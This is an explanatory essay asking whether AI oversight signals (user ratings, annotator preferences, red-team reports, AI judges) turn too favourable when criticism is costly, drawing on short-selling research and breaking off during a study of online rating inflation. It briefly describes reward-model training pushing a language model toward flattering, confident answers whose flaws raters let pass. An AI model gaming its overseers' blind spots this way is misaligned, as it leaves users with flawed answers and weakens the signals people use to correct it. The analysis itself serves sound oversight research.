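# Does Oversight of AI Become Too Favourable When Criticism Is Costly or Unrewarded?

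## How missing criticism can bias a signal

Overseeing artificial intelligence means checking what AI systems do and acting on the results. People can rarely verify every answer a model gives, so they rely on summaries such as average user ratings, scores from paid annotators, the number of flaws that outside testers report, and a second model's assessment of the first one's work. Developers use these signals to decide which version of a model to release and to train the next one.

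Every such signal depends on someone finding a fault and saying so. When this is harder or less rewarding than approving the work, some criticism is never made, and the signal can overstate the work's quality. An overstatement at a given moment is an *upward skew*, and one that grows over time is an *upward drift*. Economists have debated a similar problem in share markets since the 1970s, and most of the ideas needed here come from that debate.

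### Short selling and Miller's argument

An investor who thinks a share is underpriced can buy it, but one who thinks it is overpriced and owns none has to sell short. This means borrowing a share, selling it, and later buying one back to return to the lender, at a profit if the price has fallen. Share loans have no central market, the lender can demand the share back at any time, and most mutual funds never sell short (Lamont 2005, *Short Sale Constraints and Overpricing*). Companies also sue short sellers and hire private investigators to look into them, and Lamont's longer chapter of the same title mentions a 1995 proposal by Malaysia's Finance Ministry to punish short selling with mandatory caning. A *short-sale constraint* is any fee, rule, risk or shortage of lendable shares that makes short selling hard.

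In 1977 the economist Edward Miller argued that limits on short selling push share prices up. Investors disagree about what a share is worth, and if those who think it is overpriced can only decline to buy it, the most optimistic investors set the price.

Suppose a hundred investors value a share at $51, $52, $53 and so on up to $150, for an average of $100.50. There are ten shares, and each investor may hold one. Without short selling, the ten investors with the highest valuations ($141 and above) hold the shares, and the price settles at about $141, because at any higher price at least one share would have no willing holder. The other ninety think the share is overpriced, but those near the bottom could halve their estimates without changing the price.

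Now suppose each investor can also short one share. Each short sale adds one share that someone must hold. The market balances when 55 investors hold a share and 45 have sold one short, which leaves the ten shares that actually exist. The 55 most optimistic investors value a share at $96 or more, so the price drops to about $96. This is slightly below the average valuation because holders must still outnumber short sellers by ten. If only the ten most pessimistic investors can borrow a share to short, twenty investors must hold one and the price falls in between, at about $131.

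Wider disagreement also raises the price when investors cannot sell short. Suppose the spread of opinion doubles around the same mean, so that valuations run from $1.50 to $199.50 in steps of $2. Without short selling, the price rises to about $181, although the average investor values the share no more than before. With short selling, it falls to about $91. Much of the later research on share prices tests this link between disagreement and overpricing, and the argument is now standard. In answer to a Kent Clark Center survey, for example, the Harvard economist John Campbell wrote that the most optimistic investors set prices when short selling is impossible or expensive.

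The average opinion is often close to the right answer, though it need not be. In *Optimists, pessimists and stock prices*, Daniel, Klos and Rottke (2023) describe a contest at an English livestock show more than a century ago in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their mean guess, 1,197 pounds, was exactly right. The guess at the 95th percentile was 1,293 pounds, so averaging only the highest twentieth of the guesses would have overestimated the weight by at least 96 pounds.

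Most real constraints are costs rather than bans, and the size of the cost limits the skew. In Lamont's example, a share worth $100 that costs $1 to short can rise to $101; above that, shorting it is profitable. Daniel and colleagues model a market with equally large camps of optimists and pessimists, in which owners lend some shares for free and charge a rising fee for further loans. The price equals the average of the two camps' valuations plus half the borrowing fee. With the numbers from one of their illustrations (optimists expect a payout of 130, pessimists expect 70, and 20 of 100 shares are free to borrow), the fee is about 14 and the price about 107. If the camps' valuations had been no more than 40 apart, the free shares would have met all the demand for short selling and the price would have been right; similarly, a modest amount of criticism that is easy to voice can be enough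 when people mostly agree.

A constraint on selling explains why doubters don't sell, but not why anyone buys at the inflated price. Lamont stresses that overpricing also requires willing buyers, and one might expect those buyers to notice that the doubters are missing and ask why.

### Readers who allow for the silence

Diamond and Verrecchia (1987), in *Constraints on Short-Selling and Asset Price Adjustment to Private Information*, built a model in which traders know that pessimists cannot sell short and adjust the price to account for this. They compare Miller's market to a referendum in which people may vote "yes" or abstain, but not vote "no". If the organisers keep the old counting rule, "yes" wins too often. But because the ban on "no" votes is public, they can change the rule, for example by requiring a fixed number of "yes" votes.

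In the model, a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth one dollar or nothing. Some traders know which, and others trade because they need cash or want to save. A market maker, who quotes prices and breaks even on average, sees each purchase and sale but not the reason for it. When there is no trade, the market maker cannot tell whether nobody wanted to trade or somebody wanted to sell short and couldn't. Suppose that one trader has a reason to trade in half of all periods, half of all traders know the share's value, one in five already owns a share, and nobody may sell short. The probability of no trade is then 60% if the share is worth a dollar and 80% if it is worthless, because informed traders with bad news and no share to sell do nothing. After a period without a trade, the market maker therefore cuts the price from 50 cents to about 43. If everyone could sell short freely,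 a period without a trade would carry no information and the price would stay at 50 cents.

Prices in this model are right on average across good and bad shares, but the constraint prevents some informative sales, so prices adjust more slowly, especially to bad news. Diamond and Verrecchia also found that prices could adjust faster if a cost drove out uninformed short sellers but not informed ones, because each remaining short sale would be more informative, though they thought this unlikely on balance. Similarly, a small obstacle to other kinds of criticism might deter careless complaints but not serious ones.

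*Discounting* is a reader's correction for criticism known to be missing. Whether Miller or Diamond and Verrecchia describe the world better depends largely on how well people do it. Diether, Malloy and Scherbina (2001) present evidence on share returns that favours Miller in *Differences of Opinion and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*. They object that the market maker in Diamond and Verrecchia's rational model needs perfect knowledge of the market and has to redo the calculation between trades. Real traders may see a well-informed investor stay out and conclude that the investor thinks the price is fair. The paper also extends Miller's argument beyond short selling to any friction that keeps negative opinions hidden, such as incentives that discourage stock analysts from making gloomy forecasts.

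Experiments give some support to the doubts about discounting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which a sender could show or withhold private information. Senders showed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence when they lacked repeated feedback. A long record can also help. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, calibrated a model to eBay data and calculated that after 25 transactions buyers could correctly identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time, even though the ratings lean positive. This estimates how fast buyers can learn if they have a long record and a correct idea of the bias. Someone judging a newly released model may have neither.

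### A thousand answers

The same arithmetic applies when *raters*, people who score or compare pieces of work, judge an AI model's answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 contain a flaw. Raters notice the flaw in 150 of these answers but report it in only 60. If they raise no false alarms, the flaw rate appears to be 6% when it is really 20%.

Some flaws go unreported because raters never notice them. *Search cost* is the effort needed to find a flaw, for example by checking a citation, running the code, or reading a long proof line by line. It biases the signal upward only because raters usually approve work they haven't finished checking. If they had to reject whatever they could not confirm, the same incomplete checking would make the signal too harsh.

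Raters notice the other ninety flaws but don't report them. One possible reason is *reporting cost*, meaning what a person loses by voicing a flaw, such as a client's goodwill or an hour spent defending the complaint. Another is that reporting brings no reward. A complaint mostly helps other people, so a rater who gains nothing by filing it may not bother, even when filing is safe. The distinction between unnoticed and unreported flaws matters when choosing a remedy. Anonymity removes a fear of reprisal but doesn't help when a rater never looked for flaws, and paying per report may lead people to search harder but also to invent flaws.

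If readers know that raters report 30% of flaws, they can divide the visible rate of 6% by 0.3 to get the true rate of 20%. They can't do this without knowing the reporting rate, because 60 reports could come from 60 flaws that were all reported or from 600 flaws of which one in ten was reported. The correction also fails if the reporting rate changes without readers knowing. If raters become busier and report only 20% of flaws, the visible rate falls to 4% with no change in the answers, and readers who still divide by 0.3 will wrongly conclude that the true rate has improved to about 13%.

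Even perfect discounting for missing criticism corrects only the total number of flawed answers. Of the 940 answers that drew no complaint, 140 (about 15%) are flawed, but the record doesn't show which ones. That may be tolerable for someone deciding whether to buy the product, but it is a more serious problem for a developer who wants to reward the good answers individually.

In real cases the true number of flaws is unknown, but eBay's old feedback system allowed a reasonable attempt at estimating it. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) collected 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002. Buyers left a comment in 68% of them, and 99% of those comments were positive. They treated silence as another type of rating, counted all 25 combinations of what buyer and seller posted and in which order, and looked for the rates of satisfaction and reporting most likely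 to have produced those counts. They estimated that only 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, while 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied. Most of the unreported dissatisfaction was mild, and traders with a serious grievance were more willing to report it.

The exact percentages depend on the model, but a cruder comparison supports the same conclusion. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) reports that negative feedback followed 0.39% of 44 million American transactions in October 2011, while 1% led to a formal dispute. Dissatisfied buyers had reason not to complain publicly, since a seller might harass or sue them and, at the time of the coin auctions, could also retaliate with a bad rating. The article therefore concludes that the score should take missing feedback into account. Dellarocas and Wood had similarly asked that each trader's profile show the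 number of transactions without feedback. eBay did not publish that number, so users could not calculate what share of a trader's transactions had received no feedback.

### From ratings to training

Ratings of AI answers inform buyers and also help train the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score, so that the gap between two scores reflects how often raters prefer one answer to the other. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. During this step, the reward model takes the raters' place in judging answers that no person has read.

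In the usual version, the odds that raters prefer one answer to another equal *e* raised to the difference between the two scores. Suppose raters compare a sound answer with a flawed one that is equally good in every other way, and a rater who does not act on the flaw picks at random. In the example above, raters notice 75% of flaws. If they acted on every flaw they noticed, the sound answer would win 87.5% of the comparisons and lead by 1.95 points. If they withhold some criticism and act on only 30% of all flaws, it wins 65% and leads by 0.62 points.

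The ranking stays the same, but the penalty for the flaw has shrunk by about two thirds, so a confident tone or a compliment to the user worth 0.7 points will now outweigh it. Only differences between scores count here, so a skew that raised every score equally would do no harm. But when raters let some flaws pass more often than others, training pushes the model towards those flaws. The best-known suspected case of such a skew is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

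Developers can search preference data for biases. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a technique that estimates how much each piece of feedback affected a reward model. In experiments, the technique detected complex labeller biases.

*Red teaming* employs people to be critical. Testers deliberately try to make a system fail by getting it to produce dangerous instructions, private data or anything else the developer wants it to withhold. A red team is the nearest thing AI oversight has to a short seller, since its whole job is to find fault. Its results still depend on time and pay, so a short list of failures could mean either that the system is sound or that the team stopped early.

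### Where the analogy is weak

In Miller's market, the tenth-keenest investor alone sets the price, whereas an average rating includes everyone who gave one, so a few enthusiasts cannot set it by themselves. Prices can also rise too high because investors expect to resell, which raters cannot do. Lamont's chapter illustrates this with a 1978 model by Michael Harrison and David Kreps, in which two groups of investors both value a share index at 2,000 and disagree only about when some important news will come out. Both will pay 2,500 for it because each expects a chance to sell to the other for more than it is worth.

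The bigger difference between share markets and ratings is the profit motive. An investor who doesn't short an overpriced share forgoes more money the more overpriced it is, which is why the share in the $1 example stops at $101. A rater who stays silent about a flaw forgoes no trading profit, however bad the flaw is. Ratings have no obvious counterpart to the ceiling that the cost of short selling puts on a price, so the skew could be larger. People who use ratings are also under less pressure to allow for missing criticism. A market maker who ignores missing short sales keeps losing money, whereas someone who trusts ratings too much may never find out. Share markets therefore give a reason to expect a skew in one direction, but little guidance about its size.

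### Other reasons for a high score

The simplest alternative explanation for more favourable ratings is that the work got better. Raters may also sincerely prefer a long, confident or flattering answer to a correct one, in which case they have no criticism to withhold.

Raters cannot find some flaws with reasonable effort. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in 2,000 answers and had AI models revise each one, once with a simulated user complaint about the error and once without. They then selected the cases in which only the revision made with the complaint had removed the error, and asked a stronger model to judge which revision was better. When the larger of two models had written the revisions, the judge preferred the corrected version only 54.6% of the time. With real complaints from chat logs, the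 figure was 34%, although that result is less reliable because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automated test of whether a revision had fixed the problem. The complaint contained information the judge could not work out from the answers, so paying such a judge more or making it safer to object would not help.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer can also inflate a score, even when no single rating is biased. Suppose ten answers all have a true quality of 5, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will average about 6.5, and with a hundred answers it will average about 7.5. A developer who releases whichever version scored best should therefore expect it to be worse than its score suggests, even if every critic spoke freely.

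Because these causes can all operate at once, a high score alone doesn't show which of them produced it. A better test is to change how difficult or risky it is to criticise the work without changing the work. If the reports on the thousand answers were made anonymous and raters then reported 120 of the 150 flaws they noticed, the reported flaw rate would double from 6% to 12% with the same answers. Better work, odd tastes, flaws that raters can't see and lucky scores would not explain that increase.

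That is why the same four questions apply to a share market, an online rating system, an audit or an AI critic:

- What did it cost to find a fault and to voice it, and what did the critic stand to gain?
- Did that cost or reward change for reasons unrelated to quality?
- What happened to the price, rating or verdict when it did?
- Did the people who relied on the signal know that criticism was missing, and did they correct for it?

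## Share prices when short selling is costly, banned or made easier

Miller's argument is hard to test because nobody knows what a share is really worth. A price that looks too high may be due to a lack of short sellers, or the buyers may know something good about the company. Most studies therefore look at later returns, which should be poor if the share was overpriced. Occasionally arithmetic alone is enough to show that a share is overpriced, and the best-known example is Palm.

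### Palm and 3Com

On 2 March 2000, 3Com, a profitable seller of computer network systems, sold the public a small part of its subsidiary Palm, which made hand-held computers. It kept 95% of Palm and announced that it would give those shares to its own shareholders before the end of the year, if the US tax authority approved. Shareholders would receive about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. An investor who wanted 150 Palm shares could buy them directly, or buy 100 3Com shares and get the Palm shares later, together with a stake in everything else 3Com owned.

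Lamont, who studied the case with the economist Richard Thaler, compares the prices of Palm and 3Com after Palm's first day of trading. Palm closed at $95.06, so the 1.525 Palm shares that came with each 3Com share were worth about $145. But 3Com closed at $81.81, down from $104.13 the day before. Investors were therefore valuing the rest of 3Com at minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion in total, even though the business was profitable and held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. A share can't be worth less than zero, so at least one of the two prices was wrong.

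In theory, a trader could profit by buying one 3Com share for $81.81, shorting 1.525 Palm shares for $145, and waiting. When 3Com distributed its Palm shares, the trader would return them to the lender and keep the $63 difference, plus a free stake in the rest of 3Com. But many investors could not borrow any Palm shares, and those who could paid as much as 35% a year.

Option prices suggest how badly pessimists wanted to sell. An investor can imitate a short sale by buying the right to sell a share at a fixed price and selling the right to buy it at the same price. In Lamont's figures for 16 March, the first day of trading in Palm options, this combination amounted to selling Palm for about $39 when the share cost $55.25. Pessimists were giving up 29% of the share price to bet against Palm for eight months without borrowing shares.

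The *Wall Street Journal* ran two articles about the mispricing the next day, and the *New York Times* and *USA Today* also covered it. People who bought Palm could have read that they were overpaying, yet the gap took months to close. In this case, publicity about the missing criticism did not lead buyers to discount the shares enough to correct the price.

Palm also shows why the amount of short selling is a poor guide to overpricing. Short selling was still low in March, when the shares were more overpriced than in July. It grew slowly because a borrowed share, once sold, had to reach a buyer willing to lend it before it could be sold short again. By mid-July, short sales had reached 147.6% of all the shares issued, but most of the overpricing had gone.

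### Shares that were hard to borrow

Palm was one share in an unusually excited market. Charles Jones and Lamont studied a larger sample from 1926 to 1933, when traders borrowed scarce shares in a central market on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. The *Wall Street Journal* printed a daily list of these shares and their borrowing costs. A share joined the list when short sellers could no longer find enough of it through the usual channels. The list covered about 90 actively traded shares a month, and a few cost more than 50% a year to borrow.

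Over the year after joining the list, shares returned 1 to 2 percentage points a month less than shares in companies of similar size, or 12 to 24 points in total. A share's price relative to the company's accounting value fell from about 30% above its usual level just before the share joined the list to 5% above it three quarters later.

The losses were larger than the cost of borrowing the shares, so short sellers could have made money even after paying the fee. Something other than the fee must have kept them away. The buyers' behaviour, which Lamont calls a mystery, is harder to explain, because they could look up the borrowing cost in the newspaper and still chose to hold the shares.

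*Overconfidence, Information Diffusion, and Mispricing Persistence* (Daniel, Klos and Rottke, 2018) found similar losses in modern data. Constrained shares earned strongly negative risk-adjusted returns in the first year. For shares whose price had already been falling, the losses had roughly stopped after that year.

Shares become hard to borrow when many people think they are overpriced, so hard-to-borrow shares are an unusual group. Their low returns are good evidence that overpricing can survive when short selling is expensive, but much weaker evidence of how far the same expense would raise the price of an ordinary share. Boehme, Danielsen and Sorescu (2006), in *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation*, tested the effect of constraints more directly by sorting shares on both constraints and disagreement among investors. They found significant overvaluation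 where both were present, but no systematic overvaluation where either was missing. Miller's argument predicts this, because a ban on short selling changes little if nobody wants to sell short.

### Companies that fight short sellers

Some companies deliberately make short selling harder by suing short sellers, designing share splits to disrupt them, or asking shareholders to stop lending their shares. Solv-Ex claimed to have an economical way of extracting oil from tar-laden sand, and short sellers had been calling the company a fraud. In February 1996 it faxed its shareholders to suggest that they request their share certificates from their brokers. Doing so would have taken their shares out of the lending market, which could have forced short sellers to buy shares back at whatever price they could get.

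The share rose from about $25 just before the fax to about $35 less than three weeks later. Solv-Ex then hired private investigators and sued a well-known short seller. By July 1997 the share had fallen to $4.25 and left the exchange, and in 2000 a court ruled that the company had defrauded investors. In 1998 several other investors told the magazine *Barron's* that convicted criminals had accused them of short selling and threatened their families.

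Lamont studied 266 companies that threatened, accused or acted against short sellers between 1977 and 2002. Over the following year, the companies' shares returned about 2% a month less than expected, and returns stayed low in later years. Many of the companies proved fraudulent.

Retaliation may have kept the shares overpriced by driving critics away. Or managers may fight critics when they know the critics are right, in which case the lawsuit is a sign of a bad company and may have had little effect on the price. Lamont replies that investors would then have marked the shares down as soon as the fight became public, whereas the losses went on for years. That is a good argument that some constraint delayed the fall in price, but it doesn't separate the effect of retaliation from that of existing obstacles. Separating them would require studying companies that began to retaliate for reasons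 unrelated to their own condition.

### Why anyone buys an overpriced share

The buyers may be too optimistic, which is how Lamont explains Palm. Or they may hope to resell, as in the Harrison and Kreps model, where both groups knowingly pay more than 2,000 for the index. Everyone agrees that the index is equally likely to end at 3,000 or 1,000, but the premium arises because one group expects decisive news halfway through and the other expects none until the end.

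If the halfway news seems good, the first group will value the index at 3,000 and buy it at that price. If the news seems bad, the first group will value it at only 1,000, but the second group will ignore the news and still pay 2,000. The more optimistic group sets the halfway price in both cases, so it is equally likely to be 3,000 or 2,000. Both groups can work this out in advance, and because they plan to profit from pessimists' inability to sell short, both will pay the average, 2,500, today.

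If investors could sell short at the halfway point, the optimists would no longer set the price alone, and the extra 500 would not be guaranteed. A claim on the same final payment would cost only 2,000 from the start if nobody could resell it halfway. Palm's options were cheap compared with its shares, which fits this prediction but fits simple over-optimism equally well.

### Lending more shares at random

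The evidence so far comes mostly from shares that investors already had reason to doubt. *The Effects of Stock Lending on Security Prices* (Kaplan, Moskowitz and Sensoy, 2010) describes an experiment that used randomly chosen shares instead. A fund manager with more than $15 billion in shares had never lent any out, for fear that short sellers would push prices down, but was tempted by the fees. In the experiment, the manager offered about two-thirds of its high-fee shares to borrowers and withheld the rest.

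The first phase began on 5 September 2008 and compared 32 stocks available for lending with 20 that were withheld. As the financial crisis deepened, the manager recalled the loans after less than two weeks. The second phase ran from June to September 2009, with 19 stocks available and 9 withheld. The value of shares on loan peaked at more than $580 million in the first phase and $250 million in the second. The manager lent four especially lucrative stocks regardless of the draw, but leaving them out did not change the results.

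Fees for borrowing the available shares fell by about 2 to 3 percentage points relative to fees for the withheld ones. If high fees had been keeping prices up, the available shares should then have done worse. They did better in both phases, though neither difference was statistically significant. In the first phase the available shares lost an average of 0.26% a day, while the withheld shares lost 0.72%. In the second phase the available shares did better by 0.13 percentage points a day. When the manager recalled the first batch of loans, the recalled shares did not recover relative to the others.

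Kaplan and colleagues consider this result largely inconsistent with Miller. Pooling the two phases, they can rule out a shortfall of more than about 0.03 percentage points a day. This makes a large effect unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the size they should have expected. In the 2023 model by Daniel, Klos and Rottke, a borrowing fee raises the share price by half the amount of the fee. If short sellers plan to hold their position for a year, a fee cut of 2 to 3 points should therefore cause a one-time price fall of 1% to 1.5%. Spread over the 82 trading days of the second phase, a fall of 1.5% is less than 0.02 points a day. Over the nine trading days before the first recall, it is about 0.17 points a day, but the first phase alone could rule out only differences above 0.21.

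The study was also limited in scale. The manager's loans averaged about 5% of existing short positions in the first phase and 9% in the second, and other owners were lending the same shares throughout. Kaplan and colleagues note that their results do not show what would happen if every fund lent its shares.

### A rule that delayed short sales by minutes

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, ran a much larger trial. Since the 1930s the New York Stock Exchange had applied an "uptick rule" meant to stop short sellers from driving a falling price further down. If a share had last sold at $28.05 and the best offer from a buyer was $28.00, a short seller had to wait for someone to pay $28.05. Nasdaq, the other main US exchange, had a weaker version. From May 2005 to July 2007 the SEC suspended both rules for about a third of the roughly 3,000 companies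 in a broad share index, chosen effectively at random.

Diether, Lee and Werner (2009), in *It's SHO Time! Short-Sale Price Tests and Market Quality*, found that short selling increased in the trial shares but daily returns and volatility did not change. Black, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, rebuilt the sample with 985 trial companies and 1,969 others and followed them from before the announcement until after the trial. The number of shares sold short and not yet bought back was no higher in the trial group, and returns did not differ either. Short sales rose but open short positions did not, which suggests that the extra sales came from traders who open and close positions quickly, such as market makers. The rule had apparently not held back investors who thought a company was overpriced and were prepared to wait.

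This is unsurprising because the rule barely restricted short selling by 2005. It delayed a short sale by minutes, which hardly matters to someone betting on the share price over the next year. The smallest price step had shrunk from 12.5 cents to one cent, so the price had to rise less before a short sale could go through. About 40% of trading in Nasdaq shares took place on systems that did not apply the test.

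Even so, more than 60 papers credit the trial with indirect effects on companies and the people around them. Black and colleagues re-examined four prominent ones, including one claiming that auditors raised their fees because they feared lawsuits if short sellers drove prices down. With a sample that matched the real trial, none of the main results held up. They also searched the press and the letters that the SEC received, and found no sign that managers had objected to the trial.

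Chu, Hirshleifer and Ma (2017), in *The Causal Effect of Limits to Arbitrage on Asset Pricing Anomalies*, studied the same trial, focusing on shares that were probably overpriced. They used 11 known patterns that predict returns, such as the tendency of recent losers to keep losing. For each pattern, they measured the profit from buying the tenth of shares with the best prospects and shorting the tenth with the worst. During the trial, this profit was 0.72 percentage points a month lower among New York-listed shares exempt from the price test, and the whole difference came from the shares with poor prospects. Shorting those shares earned less, which suggests that they had been less overpriced to begin with.

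An average over all the trial companies could hide such an effect. If a constraint inflated one share in ten by 5% and did not affect the others, the average price would be only 0.5% too high. Some details of the result also support it. The effect was stronger in small and thinly traded shares and in those that the uptick rule had restricted most, and it was absent on Nasdaq. But 0.72 points a month is nearly 9% a year, which is a lot to attribute to a delay of a few minutes. Many findings from this trial have failed on re-examination, so this one is plausible but not settled.

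### Bans and approved lists

Bans restrict short selling far more than price tests do, but governments usually impose them when prices are already falling. In September 2008 the SEC banned most short sales in nearly 1,000 financial shares. Their prices jumped, but the US government announced its bank rescue programme on the same day. To separate the two effects, an early version of the main study, *Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2010), looked at shares added to the ban list later and found no rise in their prices. The published version (2013) reports that short selling of large companies' shares fell by about 77% while prices appeared unaffected.

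Other countries provide a better comparison because many of them banned short selling without rescuing banks at the same time. *Short-Selling Bans Around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2013) compared countries with different rules and dates. It found that bans failed to support prices, with the possible exception of US financial shares. Bans also made trading more expensive and slowed the adjustment of prices to news, especially in falling markets. These results are close to what Diamond and Verrecchia predicted for traders who allow for missing short sales. The American exception remains disputed. In an article about their work, Beber and Pagano mention a study by Harris, Namvar and Phillips that tried to control for the bank rescue and found that the rescue could not explain the gains in banned shares.

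Hong Kong allows short selling only in shares on an official list, which the exchange revises from time to time. Kaplan and colleagues report that Chang, Cheng and Yu found in 2007 that shares fell by around 5% over roughly the two weeks after joining the list. This looks like good evidence for Miller, but it has two weaknesses. The exchange chooses which shares to add, and may pick them for reasons connected with their prospects. Prices also did not fall significantly when the exchange announced the additions, although buyers who foresaw the effect of short selling should have lowered their bids then.

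South Korea made the most recent large change when it banned all short selling from 6 November 2023. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Decides to Ban Stock Short Selling Until June 2024* (2023) lists high interest rates, geopolitical risk and unusual volatility in Korean shares among the reasons. Song's *South Korea's stock market soars as short selling ban takes effect* (2023) reports that the main Kospi index rose 5.66% on the first day and the smaller Kosdaq 7.34%. Investors expected short sellers to close their positions, which they do by buying shares, so part of the jump may have been a brief rush of purchases.

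The gains in heavily shorted shares did not last. Asia Business Daily's *5 of Top 10 KOSPI Stocks Show Lower Gains Than KOSPI* reports that these shares showed no clear direction after two weeks. In February 2024 KED Global listed several heavily shorted companies whose shares had fallen 13% to 29% during the ban.

Short selling resumed on 31 March 2025, after an extension of the ban. By then, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Stock Short Selling to be Fully Reinstated from March 31* (2025), 83 institutions that had accounted for 85.6% of short sales before the ban had installed systems to prevent naked short selling (selling shares without borrowing them first). Both indices fell by about 3% on the first day, according to The Blue Roof's *Short Selling Returns to a Battered Stock Market*, and Chessum (2025), in *From Ban to Boom*, describes a surge in share lending. The rise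 when the ban began and the fall when it ended are what we would expect from Miller's argument. However, these are single-day movements, and there were no exempt shares to compare them with because the ban covered every Korean share.

### A market with a known value

A laboratory experiment avoids most of these difficulties because the experimenter sets the asset's value. In *Short Sale Constraints, Divergence of Opinion and Asset Value* (Fellner and Theissen, 2011), groups of ten students in Bonn traded an asset that was worth either 100 or 200 units with equal probability. In most sessions, each trader received a private hint about which it was. The hints were right 60% of the time in some sessions and 80% in others, and by the paper's measure, disagreement was about six times as wide with the 80% hints. Every group traded for ten periods with short selling and ten without.

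Banning short selling raised prices by about 5 units, or 3.3% of the asset's average value of 150. The effect was about as large in later periods and among people who had taken part before. But the effect did not grow when traders disagreed more, which contradicts the second half of Miller's argument. Fellner and Theissen suggest this is because their traders knew exactly how reliable the hints were. Real investors are often too confident in their own information, so they may hold on to a disagreement that well-informed traders would partly discount.

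The short-selling ban raised the average price from 128 to 133 even in sessions without hints, where there was nothing to disagree about. Both prices are below the asset's average value of 150, so the ban brought the price closer to that value, which shows that a higher price is not always an upward skew.

In sessions with hints, the ban raised prices mostly when the asset was bad. With the less reliable hints, the price rose from 141 to 152 for an asset worth 100, but only from 152 to 153 for one worth 200. With the more reliable hints, the prices rose by about 7 and 2 units respectively. Only the first of these four differences is statistically clear, so the pattern is tentative. It makes sense, though, because more traders have a reason to sell short when the asset is bad, so a ban stops more of them.

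### How the findings fit together

Differences in the size of the obstacle explain much of the apparent conflict. Palm cost up to 35% a year to borrow, when it was available at all, and some of the shares from the 1920s and 1930s cost more than 50%. Loans in the Kaplan experiment cost an average of 2.6% a year in the first phase and 1.6% in the second, and the SEC's price tests delayed short sales by a few minutes. If the size of the obstacle limits how overpriced a share can get, we should expect large pricing errors in the first two cases and undetectable ones in the last two.

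The results also depend on which shares were studied. Jones and Lamont studied shares that short sellers were competing to borrow, whereas the SEC drew at random from a broad index in which few companies were badly overpriced at any moment. The low returns in the first group and the lack of difference in the second can both be correct, because the first result shows how bad overpricing gets where critics are most eager, and the second shows how much an average price changes when criticism becomes slightly easier.

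An experiment on part of a market can also miss effects that appear only when the whole market changes. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2008) found in *Unshackling Short Sellers* that when the SEC abolished the price tests for all shares in 2007, short selling on the New York Stock Exchange increased markedly even in shares that had been exempt for two years. They suggest that full repeal made it easier to short many shares at once, as some trading strategies require. For the same reason, one fund's decision to lend is weak evidence about a market in which every fund lends.

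The 2008 bans fit this pattern less well. They severely restricted short selling, but outside the US they did not support prices. One possible reason is that a ban stops only people who don't own the share. Banks had many shareholders, and any who turned pessimistic could still sell. Another is that the bans were public and uniform, so buyers knew that short sellers' views were missing from the price and could allow for this, as in Diamond and Verrecchia's model. Neither explanation has been cleanly tested, and the Palm case shows that public knowledge does not always prevent overpricing.

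Removing a cost may also have little effect if other things deter critics. Lamont points out that most large companies are easy to short, yet most investors never do so. During the technology boom of 1999 and 2000, anyone could cheaply bet against the Nasdaq index, but short selling of Nasdaq shares declined as prices rose. He suggests unfamiliarity, institutional rules, risk and culture as possible reasons.

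### What carries over to other critics

The percentages from these studies apply to shares and should not be applied to other settings. The comparisons are more useful for choosing what to measure in those settings and for spotting weak evidence.

Freelancers can retaliate against a client who rates them badly, and companies can replace a critical auditor. The closest share-market evidence is Lamont's sample of companies that fought short sellers, but troubled companies may be the most likely to fight. A convincing study of ratings or audits needs to examine a change in critics' exposure to retaliation that the criticised party did not choose.

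Rules about annotators' pay often apply to everyone on a project at once, like the Korean ban on short selling. A before-and-after comparison then also picks up the effects of anything else that changed on the same date. The ChatGPT update of April 2025, like the American ban of September 2008, is a single event with several possible causes, so it cannot show how much each cause contributed.

A bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws, resembles the lending experiment: it makes criticism more attractive for particular products that other people may already be checking for flaws. The Palm case is a reason not to judge how flawed a product is by the number of reports, because a sudden rise may only mean that critics have gained access.

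Researchers can test automated judges and AI critics as Fellner and Theissen tested traders, using work whose quality they already know. The Bonn results are a reason to report good and bad work separately, because missing criticism may barely change the verdict on good answers while letting many bad ones through. For schemes that reward an AI critic, the SEC trial suggests first checking whether the reward changed what the critic does. If it didn't, a change in the final verdict probably has another cause.

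## Public and private ratings on an online labour market

Ratings on an online marketplace come closer than share prices to showing what silent pessimists thought, because the site records who rated whom, when, and in what words. One freelance marketplace also asked its customers for a second, confidential rating, so researchers could compare what people said about a job in public and in private. The records span about ten years, long enough to look for upward drift as well as a skew at a single moment.

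In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied an online labour market where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. When a job ends, the employer gives one to five stars for each of six aspects of the work, including skill and communication, and can add a comment. The site combines the stars into a public score for the job and shows each freelancer's average score to future employers.

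The average score rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs that earned five stars rose from 33% to 85%. (The paper describes this as a six-year rise, although its chart covers 2007 to 2016.) The share that earned three stars or less fell from nearly 30% to less than 4%. Average ratings also rose at all four other marketplaces for which the researchers obtained data: a rival freelance site, a home-sharing service, a rental site for durable goods and a service that assigns customers a nearby provider.

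### Better work or lower standards

Scores could have risen because freelancers improved, bad ones left or the site got better at matching people with jobs. Filippas and his co-authors first checked whether the mix of jobs had changed. The same rise appeared among first-time employers, first-time freelancers, jobs worth less than $100, jobs worth more than $1,000 and the two most common kinds of task. A change in the mix is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the work could still have improved in all of these groups.

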